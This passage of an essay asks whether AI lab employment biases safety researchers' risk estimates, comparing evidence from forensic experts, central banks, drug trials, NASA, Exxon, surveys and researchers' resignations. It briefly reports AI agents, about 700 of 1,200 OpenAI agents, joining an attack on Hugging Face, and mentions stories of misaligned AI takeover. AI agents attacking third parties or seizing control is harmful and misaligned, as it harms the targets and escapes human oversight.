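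The call also falls short of what Soares asked for. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm Over Pace Of AI Development* points out that Amodei isn't proposing a full stop or a moratorium on training. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay appeared. A few extra years would help if alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine or running the Apollo program, but might achieve nothing if it is closer to solving P versus NP.

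Anthropic's chief executive has favored slower progress since September 2026, so an Anthropic researcher's call for it is little evidence of whether the company tolerates dissent. A better test is whether researchers feel free to say so if they think everyone, including Anthropic, should stop.

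## What has been measured in other professions?

An employer's interest suggests which way a researcher might lean, but not how far. Studies of other professions have measured this. Courts, central banks and drug companies rely on many experts who judge similar questions, so studies can compare the answers of experts paid by different parties. At NASA and Exxon, outsiders could also compare what employees thought with what the organisation told the public.

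### Experts who thought they knew who was paying

Some American courts can keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends if he seems likely to offend again. The prosecution and the defence each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess him, and in real cases the experts tend to favour the side that pays them. This might be just a selection effect, with lawyers choosing experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can't show why the experts are partial, because they aren't true experiments.

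Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran the experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced psychiatrists and psychologists a two-day workshop on the relevant tests in exchange for some paid consulting. The 108 experts in the final study all read the files of the same four real offenders. The researchers randomly led each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence wanted the opinion.

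Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought they were working for the defence. The association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* calls the effect dramatic and says it was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools. That tool asks the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse, while the other mainly counts facts in the record, such as earlier convictions.

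The experts were randomly assigned to the two groups, so selection can't explain the difference. However, the results don't establish whether the experts' beliefs shifted or whether some knowingly shaded their answers to please a client. The experts gave their scores to the side they thought had hired them, and nobody asked for a second, private score. Murrie thinks the bias was largely sincere. In Medical Xpress' *Forensic experts may be biased by the side that retains them* (2013), he says it left experts "less objective than they thought".

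*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that this happens because an expert hired by one side starts to feel part of a team, and then pays more attention to evidence that suits the team. Few experts would notice this in themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and trusted willpower and introspection to correct it. The Anthropic employee who never thought about the shares while arguing for costly measures may have relied on the same kind of introspection.

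The experiment's main weakness is that it had no neutral group to compare with the prosecution and defence groups. It shows how much the two groups differed, but not which one moved further from what the same experts would have said without a client.

The difference between the two scoring tools matters most for AI. Forensic experts had instructions for scoring even the subjective one. Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment difficulty, only loose comparisons such as Olah's scale, so loyalty could affect their answers even more. But the forensic experts could easily guess what their client wanted to hear. A lab's wishes may be harder to guess, because it may want its safety staff both to find faults before customers do and to conclude that the model is ready to sell.

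### Researchers who assess their employer's policy or product

A short consulting job ties someone to an employer less strongly than a career does. Central banks employ economists for decades, and after the 2008 financial crisis many of those economists had to judge their own employer's main policy, quantitative easing (QE), which meant buying huge amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy.

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of such policies in the United States, Britain and the euro area, and compared those with at least one central-bank author to those with none. The effects in the table are for bond purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output.

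| | Central-bank papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak rise in output | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Median peak rise in output | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Average peak rise in prices | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Share reporting a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

The central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts. The gap in estimates hardly changed when Fabo and colleagues looked only at published papers, and it remained when they accounted for the type of economic model.

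Selection could explain all of this, since economists who believe in government intervention may apply to central banks while sceptics stay at universities. Fabo and colleagues say they have no evidence for or against that explanation, but they found two hints that employers' wishes also matter.

There is a hint that central-bank economists' findings affect their promotion. Fabo and colleagues found 33 cases in which a central-bank author stayed in central banking and had a recorded career change within five years of the paper. In these cases, an estimated effect on output one standard deviation larger went with about half a rank of extra promotion, such as moving halfway from economist to senior economist. The result is fragile. It was no longer significant when they added authors with no recorded career change, and they found no such relationship for estimated effects on inflation. Even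 a solid correlation could arise because people devoted to their bank both work hard and view its policies favorably.

The other hint comes from Germany, where the leaders of the central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed the European programme. Bundesbank economists' average estimate of the peak effect on output was 0.88 percentage points below that of academics, while the average for other euro-area central bankers was 0.44 points above it. If central bankers found large effects simply because they believed in central banking, the Bundesbank's economists should have found them too. Only two Bundesbank papers studied output, so this is very weak evidence.

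If the German pattern is real, staff lean towards their leaders' views, optimistic or not. At a lab whose chief executive warns of catastrophe, the same tendency could raise researchers' estimates of the risk. Labs also hire many safety researchers because those researchers worry about AI, while central banks had no comparable reason to recruit people who doubted QE. We therefore can't infer from the central-bank results even whether lab researchers' estimates would be higher or lower than outsiders'.

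A survey by Fabo and colleagues shows how easily managers can get involved in research at banks. It asked 54 heads of research how their banks handled papers, and 24 replied. Managers always reviewed drafts before release at nine of those banks and often did so at five more. Such reviews can improve a paper without biasing it, and the survey couldn't distinguish reviews meant to help from those driven by worry about the findings.

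One technical objection to the main finding is that ordinary regression squares each paper's distance from the fitted line, so a few extreme estimates can dominate the result. *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (Weale and Wieladek, 2023) repeated the analysis with methods that give extremes less weight. In the simplest comparison, the extra peak effect on output reported in central-bank papers shrank from 0.164 percentage points to 0.062 with one method and 0.018 with another. Neither of the smaller figures differed significantly from zero. The findings on tone and promotion held up.

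Weale and Wieladek disclose that they have a stake too, since the 54 studies include one they wrote together while at the Bank of England. The original four economists replied in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* that the extreme estimates deserve full weight because most come from influential central-bank papers in respectable journals. Two of the four, Fabo and Jančoková, work for central banks, and their conclusion doesn't flatter their employers.

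Which method is better depends on what one wants to know. The typical central banker may report about the same effect as the typical academic, while a few prominent ones report enormous effects. There would then be little sign of general pressure, but people who read only the prominent papers would still get an overly optimistic picture. The same could happen at a lab with one famous optimist and a hundred colleagues with ordinary views.

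Medicine has far more data. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated a review of industry sponsorship for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the update covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results resembled those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an older version of 48 studies. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than other research to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that the treatment was beneficial, and less likely to find harms.

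*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This difference is only 12 percentage points, but it means the odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with industry funding alone. The rates were almost the same when trials were compared by authorship, at 92% with an industry author and 79% without.

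The main weakness of comparing company-funded drug trials with other trials is that companies don't choose at random which trials to fund. They fund drugs that earlier work suggests will succeed, which would produce more good results even if every investigator were impartial. They can also test a drug against a weak rival treatment or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Because none of this requires a researcher to misjudge anything, the medical evidence mostly shows what sponsors choose to study and release, and is little guide to what anyone privately believes. At an AI lab, it is more relevant to how safety tests are chosen and papers are reviewed than to what a researcher thinks about alignment.

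AI safety also has too few comparable studies for anyone to repeat the measurement. A researcher would need about 130 studies in each group, all with roughly the same definition of success, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 92% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level. There are thousands of drug trials, and they often measure similar outcomes, while tests of alignment methods vary in the models and tasks they use and in what they count as aligned.

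### Private belief and official statement

None of these comparisons could establish what the experts privately thought. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of bargaining experiments that came closer. The experimenters randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and gave both the same case file. Before negotiating, each player privately predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did. The players had no reason to misstate these predictions, so their roles had changed what they believed.

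Players who learned their role only after reading the file disagreed much less than those who knew it beforehand. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias arises as people read, because those who already know their side give more weight to the facts that help it. The file then seems to them to favour that side.

The bias can be modest. In another experiment, people thought $35.24 was fair pay for the longer of two jobs when they imagined having done it themselves, and $30.29 when somebody else had, a difference of 16%. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study that also found self-serving views of fairness among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, where people had more at stake than in the laboratory.

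Someone who joins a lab straight after university will read most of the evidence on alignment already knowing which side they are on, like the players who learned their role first. But the players were acting out a lawsuit for small sums, and lawsuits encourage each side to see the other as an opponent. The experimenters could also compare every guess with a real judge's figure, whereas nobody has such a figure to check an estimate of alignment difficulty against.

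In a large organisation, it is harder to tell whether people believe what they say. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean an expected loss of about one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

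Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were over thirty times as optimistic as NASA's own engineers, although both groups knew the engines well. The disagreement was therefore not simply between candid engineers and complacent managers.

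The Shuttle's later record fit the engineers' estimate for the whole vehicle better than the managers'. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

Feynman offered two explanations for that figure and didn't choose between them. The managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, which would be a reporting gap. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

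His account of the booster rockets shows how a sincere belief of this kind could grow. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals on earlier flights. The damage on one flight was a third as deep as a cut that had made a seal fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three", although the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. Each flight that landed safely made the next one easier to approve.

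Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if shuttles failed once in 100 flights, as engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed, so those successes were very weak evidence against the estimate. The same arithmetic applies when AI developers argue that known faults in their models have not yet led to a catastrophe.

Feynman gathered several of the estimates in interviews after the accident, which may have made engineers more pessimistic. But he also had flight records, which didn't depend on their mood. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer for Shuttle launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, though Feynman thought a mature and carefully inspected rocket might fail less than once in 100 flights.

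The case also compares groups of people rather than one person's private and public estimates. The nearest equivalent at a lab would be a risk report that gave the leaders' view when the safety researchers disagreed with it. Those researchers might have told their managers frankly what they thought.

Exxon's message clearly diverged from its scientists' work. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003, 10 of which were consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the projections were variants from the same graph, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12, so Supran and colleagues report an accuracy of 63% to 83%. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched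 those of university and government scientists within the margin of error.

Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that the world lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been making such predictions for two decades.

Working for an oil company evidently didn't distort these forecasts much. The forecasts weren't all secret either, since five of the twelve documents that contained them were peer-reviewed papers. But the people who spoke for the company gave a different account from its scientists. A lab's public statements can likewise differ from what its researchers think, and its executives may not be candid even when its researchers publish accurate papers.

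Supran and colleagues are not neutral about Exxon. Two of the three have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, and the study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. The team could examine only the internal documents that had become public. But anyone can check Exxon's old forecasts against the temperature record.

Exxon's scientists are the closest match here to a lab's safety team, because the company paid them to study a danger created by its own product. Their work was easier to check, though, because they used physical models that outsiders could rerun, often worked with academic co-authors, and predicted temperatures that could later be measured. Estimates of alignment difficulty don't come from models of that kind, so a historian looking for understatement would have to compare what researchers published with what they wrote privately. Journalists uncovered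 Exxon's internal memos only in 2015, almost four decades after the earliest was written.

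## Do researchers inside labs give lower risk estimates than those outside?

Outsiders eventually read some of Exxon's internal memos, but they can't read what safety researchers write privately inside the labs. The nearest substitute is an anonymous survey in which lab staff and outsiders answer the same question. Respondents who trust the anonymity should give answers close to their private views. A difference between the two groups would then reflect who ends up working at labs and how working there changes their beliefs, but not the gap between what they believe and what they say publicly.

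Most surveys of AI researchers can't show even that much, because they group lab safety staff with everyone else in industry. The best comparison dates from 2021 and includes only a small number of people at one lab, OpenAI. The typical respondent there gave about the same estimate as the typical outsider when the staff of one very pessimistic charity are excluded.

### Surveys that mix lab safety staff with everyone else

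The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, according to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. If a change of wording can double the answer, it makes little sense to compare insiders and outsiders who were asked different questions.

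AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a median of 5% in both industry and academia.

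Equal medians can hide a sizeable difference because respondents tend to choose round numbers. If a fifth of each group answered exactly 5%, both medians would be 5% even if 31% of one group and 49% of the other gave a higher figure. In another question, respondents estimated how likely the overall effect of human-level AI was to be good or bad. The median industry respondent gave slightly higher probabilities to good outcomes than the median academic did, but both gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome.

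Estimates depended more on how much thought people had given the subject than on their sector. Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Safety researchers think about it for a living, so they may differ from other AI researchers wherever they work. Labs also employ far too few of them to move the industry median.

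AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers, with about a tenth of those invited responding. These figures combine all respondents, whether or not they work at labs. The median had doubled in about a year, so comparing insiders in one year with outsiders in another could mistake a general trend for an effect of employment. Individual public estimates are also hard to compare. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, which the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), covers the next decade, while the AI Impacts question has no deadline.

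In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for their biggest worry about AI, without asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risks. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that share was about the same in academia and industry, and a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. But someone who puts extinction at 10% might still name job losses because they seem almost certain. The answers therefore measure priorities rather than risk estimates, and the survey doesn't separate lab safety staff from other researchers.

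Industry researchers do seem to differ from academics on an issue closer to their employers' finances. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of industry researchers wanted to let AI companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission. The gap is small, and people who approve of such training may be more willing to work in industry.

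Severin Field came closer to the right groups. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. He sorted them into safety researchers, academics and people in industry, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements show the pattern:

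| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated and slightly less inclined to agree with the other two statements. The percentages Field gives for each occupation work out to only about 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. With groups that small, the difference of 0.30 in the first row has a margin of error of about ±0.7.

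The difference between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, at 1.7 points or more in the first row. Safety researchers at labs should therefore be compared with safety researchers elsewhere, because a comparison with academics in general would mostly measure how safety researchers differ from other people in AI. Field's results can't show whether labs affect their safety staff, because most of the safety researchers in his survey came from a fellowship in Cambridge, and a safety researcher at a lab could have ticked either "AI safety" or "industry".

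The same goes for the poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. A sample of that size would include few, if any, lab safety staff.

### Bensinger's 2021 survey

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) provides the best available comparison. Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity known for its pessimism about alignment. He invited about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them (38%) answered between 3 and 26 May. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres passed the survey on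 to their colleagues.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. The median was 30% when the question instead gave the reason as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

Neither question measures alignment difficulty. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible could give a low answer to the first, because more research wouldn't help, and a high answer to the second. One respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave this possibility as one reason for the difference.

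The second question is closer to catastrophic risk. Bensinger's breakdown by employer gives these results for it:

| Employer named | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Any organisation except MIRI (includes OpenAI) | 28% | 26% |
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| None | 45% | 35% |

The median estimate from OpenAI's researchers was no more optimistic than the wider group's, but their mean estimate was lower. The size of that gap depends heavily on who counts as an outsider. Of the 27 people who named an employer, five worked at MIRI. If five of the other 22 worked at OpenAI, the remaining 17 averaged about 30%, 9 points above OpenAI. Including the five from MIRI raises the outsiders' average to 41% and the gap to 21 points, so the MIRI respondents account for more than half of the gap.

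MIRI's staff are clearly affected by selection, because people who find alignment easy have little reason to work there. Without them, the 9-point gap could easily be chance. If individual answers typically differ from their group's average by about 20 points, the margin of error on the gap is about 20 points. OpenAI's researchers could then have been anywhere from 29 points more optimistic than the outsiders to 11 points more pessimistic. If between three and nine OpenAI researchers responded, the gap would be between 8 and 12 points, which is still well within the margin of error.

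Very slight selection could also produce such a gap. For example, half of all safety researchers might put the risk at 10% and the other half at 46%. If three of the five at OpenAI were optimists, compared with six of the 17 outsiders, the averages would differ by 9 points even without any influence from employers. Replacing one of OpenAI's three optimists with a pessimist would shrink the gap to less than 2 points.

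The survey also dates from May 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when far less money was at stake. Bensinger didn't list Anthropic among the organisations he contacted. He warned that some respondents might have leaned towards higher answers because they knew he thought the risk was high. That would raise everyone's estimates, but perhaps not equally.

### Who answers, and who names an employer

The last row of Bensinger's table is a reason to be careful with the others. The 17 people who named no employer gave a mean estimate of 45%, higher than the 28% among those who named an employer other than MIRI. Some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. Others may have been worried lab employees who preferred not to be identified. If just two of them worked at OpenAI and put the risk at 70%, OpenAI's average would rise from 21% to 35%, and its researchers would look more pessimistic than the 17 people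 who named an employer other than OpenAI or MIRI.

No respondent named DeepMind as an employer. Across the whole survey, about 23% of the people invited both answered and named an employer. If DeepMind's representative had passed the survey to ten people who were each 23% likely to do both, there would be about a 7% chance that none of them did. A former communications employee commenting on Ngo's essay recalled that DeepMind was discouraging its researchers from talking about extinction at the time. If that recollection is correct, caution is a plausible explanation, but the representative may also have forgotten to send the survey.

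An employee who wants to stay anonymous has to trust the person running the survey as well as the published results. Bensinger removed respondents' names before he released the data, so he had seen at least some of them. He also asked what kind of research people did, and knowing someone's employer and speciality can narrow a small team down to one or two people. At OpenAI, a colleague announced the survey in an 85-person Slack channel.

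Fear of being identified can bias a survey's result even if everyone who answers is honest. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 60 put the risk at 10% and 40 put it at 40%, for an average of 22%. If 40% of the calm researchers answer but only 20% of the worried ones do, the survey average is 17.5%. If the worried researchers are more eager to answer and the two response rates swap, the average is 27%. Higher response rates leave less room for this error. If 90% of the calm group and 80% of the worried group answered, the average would be 21%.

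Surveys can also miss people who are less worried about AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective (Scientific American). If others who doubted the risk also declined, the survey's risk estimates would be too high. This would distort a comparison between insiders and outsiders only if it happened more often in one of the groups.

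*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, gives some idea of how many lab employees want to remain anonymous. In akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Their reasons may have had as much to do with journalists or strangers online as with their managers. Still, if nearly a quarter of the people willing to sign a petition withhold their names, a survey that asks for a name and an employer will probably miss some worried staff.

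No anonymous poll of lab safety staff from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, filmed interviews with 22 people and released 12 of them, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania quotes interviewees' estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from at least 10% to about 50%. Palisade acknowledges that the group isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to accept. Appearing on camera also meant giving up anonymity, so people with the most to fear would be the least likely to take part.

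For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project for the independent safety organisation FAR.AI, Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how it might happen, and how likely it was. Seven broadly accepted the standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions and partly because he could reach them, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews can show which views exist in the field, but with so few people, chosen this way, comparing answers by employer would be weak evidence of how labs affect their staff's views.

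### Outsiders who need the labs

Even a perfect survey with thousands of answers could miss the pressure if outsiders feel it too. Researchers outside the labs have their own reasons to stay on good terms with them. Many independent safety researchers need a lab's cooperation to study its newest models, and some hope to work at a lab later. Independent organisations may also hope to receive some of the shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity.

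Outside researchers sometimes study a lab's systems at the lab's invitation, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI invited METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour. They found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which reflected badly on OpenAI. But an organisation that depends on such invitations has to consider whether harsh public criticism will keep it from getting the next one.

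Some people in the field worry about this dependence. When McLean asked what mistakes the safety movement had made, people often said that it had fuelled the race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, and that it had done too little independent thinking.

A small gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates would show only that employment adds little to whatever pressure outsiders already feel. Suppose both groups privately put the risk at 25% but say 20% because they don't want to annoy the labs. A survey of their stated views would find no difference, even though everyone was understating the risk by 5 percentage points. If depending on the labs had instead changed what they believed, even a perfectly anonymous survey would not detect it.

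Outsiders can also depend on people who want to hear that the risk is high. A charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its researchers concluded that one was very unlikely. This pressure could make lab employees look too optimistic by comparison, even if their estimates were unbiased.

A better study would compare outside safety researchers who depend on the labs with those who don't. Researchers would count as dependent if they receive lab money, need special access or plan to work at a lab. If the dependent group gave lower risk estimates, dependence might be the reason, but so might selection, because researchers who think the labs are likely to cause a catastrophe have a good reason to refuse their money.

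## Do researchers' statements change when they join or leave a lab?

Surveys compare researchers inside labs with outsiders, and the two groups may have differed before the insiders joined. When a researcher changes employer, we can compare statements by the same person, so differences in who chooses to join a lab can't explain the change. But the evidence about AI may also have changed between the two statements, because it changes quickly. A researcher who sounds more worried after resigning may feel freer to speak, or may have been alarmed by recent developments.

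Researchers who leave a lab sometimes say when their doubts began, which helps show whether they kept quiet about them while working there or changed their minds later. The subject of the doubts also matters, because a researcher can speak openly about the dangers of AI and still withhold an opinion of the company.

| Person and move | Said before | Said after | Reason given | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
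| Paul Christiano, left OpenAI, 2021 | Misaligned AI costs about 10% of the future's expected value (2019) | 22% chance of an AI takeover (2023) | To do more theoretical research | None of these, since the questions differ |
| Geoffrey Hinton, left Google, May 2023 | AI wiping out humanity is "not inconceivable" | 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years (2024) | To speak without weighing the effect on Google | Belief shift while employed, and probably a small reporting gap |
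| Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI, April 2024 | AI could do almost any remote job within about four years | 70% chance of catastrophe | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Reporting gap about OpenAI, but not about how soon AI would arrive |
| Jan Leike, left OpenAI for Anthropic, May 2024 | Defended OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research | OpenAI put products before safety; by 2026, alignment looked increasingly solvable | Disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities | Reporting gap about OpenAI, then a belief shift towards optimism |
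| Miles Brundage, left OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy research that the company reviewed | Neither the labs nor the world are ready for very powerful AI | Independence, and limits on publishing | Some reporting gap and possibly some belief shift, by his own account |
| Joe Carlsmith, joined Anthropic, November 2025 | Double-digit chance that AI destroys humanity's future | More essays on AI, including one on slowing it down | Thought he might do the most good there | Too little to judge |
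| Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic, February 2026 | Technical work on safeguards | The world is in peril, and not only from AI | Nothing specific | None of these |
| Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, September 2026 | No widely reported estimate | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Didn't want to take part in a race | Belief shift about what one careful company can achieve |
| David Robinson, left OpenAI, October 2026 | Unsure whether OpenAI was changing fast enough | OpenAI isn't nearly careful enough | A culture he thought he couldn't change from inside | Reporting gap or new evidence |

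### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google after working there for a decade. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had acted very responsibly. So he had been considering the impact on Google until then, which is a mild form of self-censorship.

Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about AI risk while he worked at Google. In 2015, The New Yorker quoted him as saying that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, though he didn't expect AI to reach that point before 2070. In March 2023, before he resigned, he told CBS News that he used to think general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away and now thought it might take 20 years or less.

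Hinton was more guarded about extinction. When the CBS interviewer asked for a number, he replied that it was "not inconceivable" and "That's all I'll say". Within weeks he had left Google and was telling the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. AI can hardly have changed much in that time, so some of the change in tone probably came from a gap between what he believed and what he had been saying publicly. We don't know how large that gap was. He gave the BBC his figure of 10–20% only in December 2024, and he may not have had a number in mind when CBS asked.

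### The people who left OpenAI in 2024

Several of OpenAI's leavers that year changed what they said about the company much more than what they said about AI.

Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. When he resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In another post that day, quoted in part by Fortune (2025), he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. The public had heard little about this disagreement while he was giving interviews about the team's plan, so there was a gap between what he thought of his employer and what he said about it publicly.

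Nothing in those posts suggests that Leike privately thought alignment was harder than he said. In 2023 he had put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90%, a range so wide that almost nothing he said later could contradict it. He attributes the optimism he later expressed at Anthropic to test results. Moving from a company whose priorities he distrusted to one he preferred may also have made him more optimistic. That would be a sensible reason to lower his estimate of the risk, but not to think alignment is easier.

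Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In November 2023 he publicly debated on LessWrong how soon AI could do nearly all the work people do remotely. His median answer was four years. The other two participants, neither of whom worked at a lab, gave medians of 13 and 40 years. Two months after leaving, he told the New York Times that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027, much the same forecast. OpenAI had evidently not stopped him from publishing one of the most alarming forecasts in the field. After he left and refused to sign the exit agreement, he added that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when such AI arrived.

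Brundage had complained about how many people reviewed what he wrote. In his farewell essay, he said he was also leaving partly because he found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day. He was sure this had biased his analysis somewhat, which few people who have worked at a lab admit about their own work. He couldn't say which of his conclusions were affected, so readers can't correct for the bias.

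He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for very powerful AI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. If he was right about them, the public wasn't hearing some of what people inside the company told each other, and his resignation publicized an opinion that was already common there.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wrote that he wanted to return to hands-on research and was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment work. Jan Leike, who made the same move in May, had complained then that his team sometimes struggled to get computing power. The two gave opposite accounts of how well OpenAI had supported them. They ran different teams and both accounts may be accurate, but either one alone would give a poor picture of the company.

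### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He was not a safety researcher, and he was no better placed than other technical staff to judge whether alignment methods will work. His evidence is strongest on how fast models are improving and on what colleagues say to each other.

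Nolan dates his announcement to a Monday, while Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, dates it to a Tuesday. Tuesday is correct, at least in California. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the ID of his post corresponds to shortly after 5 p.m. there on 8 September 2026.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares start to vest after six. He therefore gave up all the Anthropic shares he had been promised, though the article doesn't give their value. Mills points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and presumably kept vested stock. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly, so his criticism went against his remaining financial interest.

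All this makes it hard to doubt that he meant what he wrote, but giving up money doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

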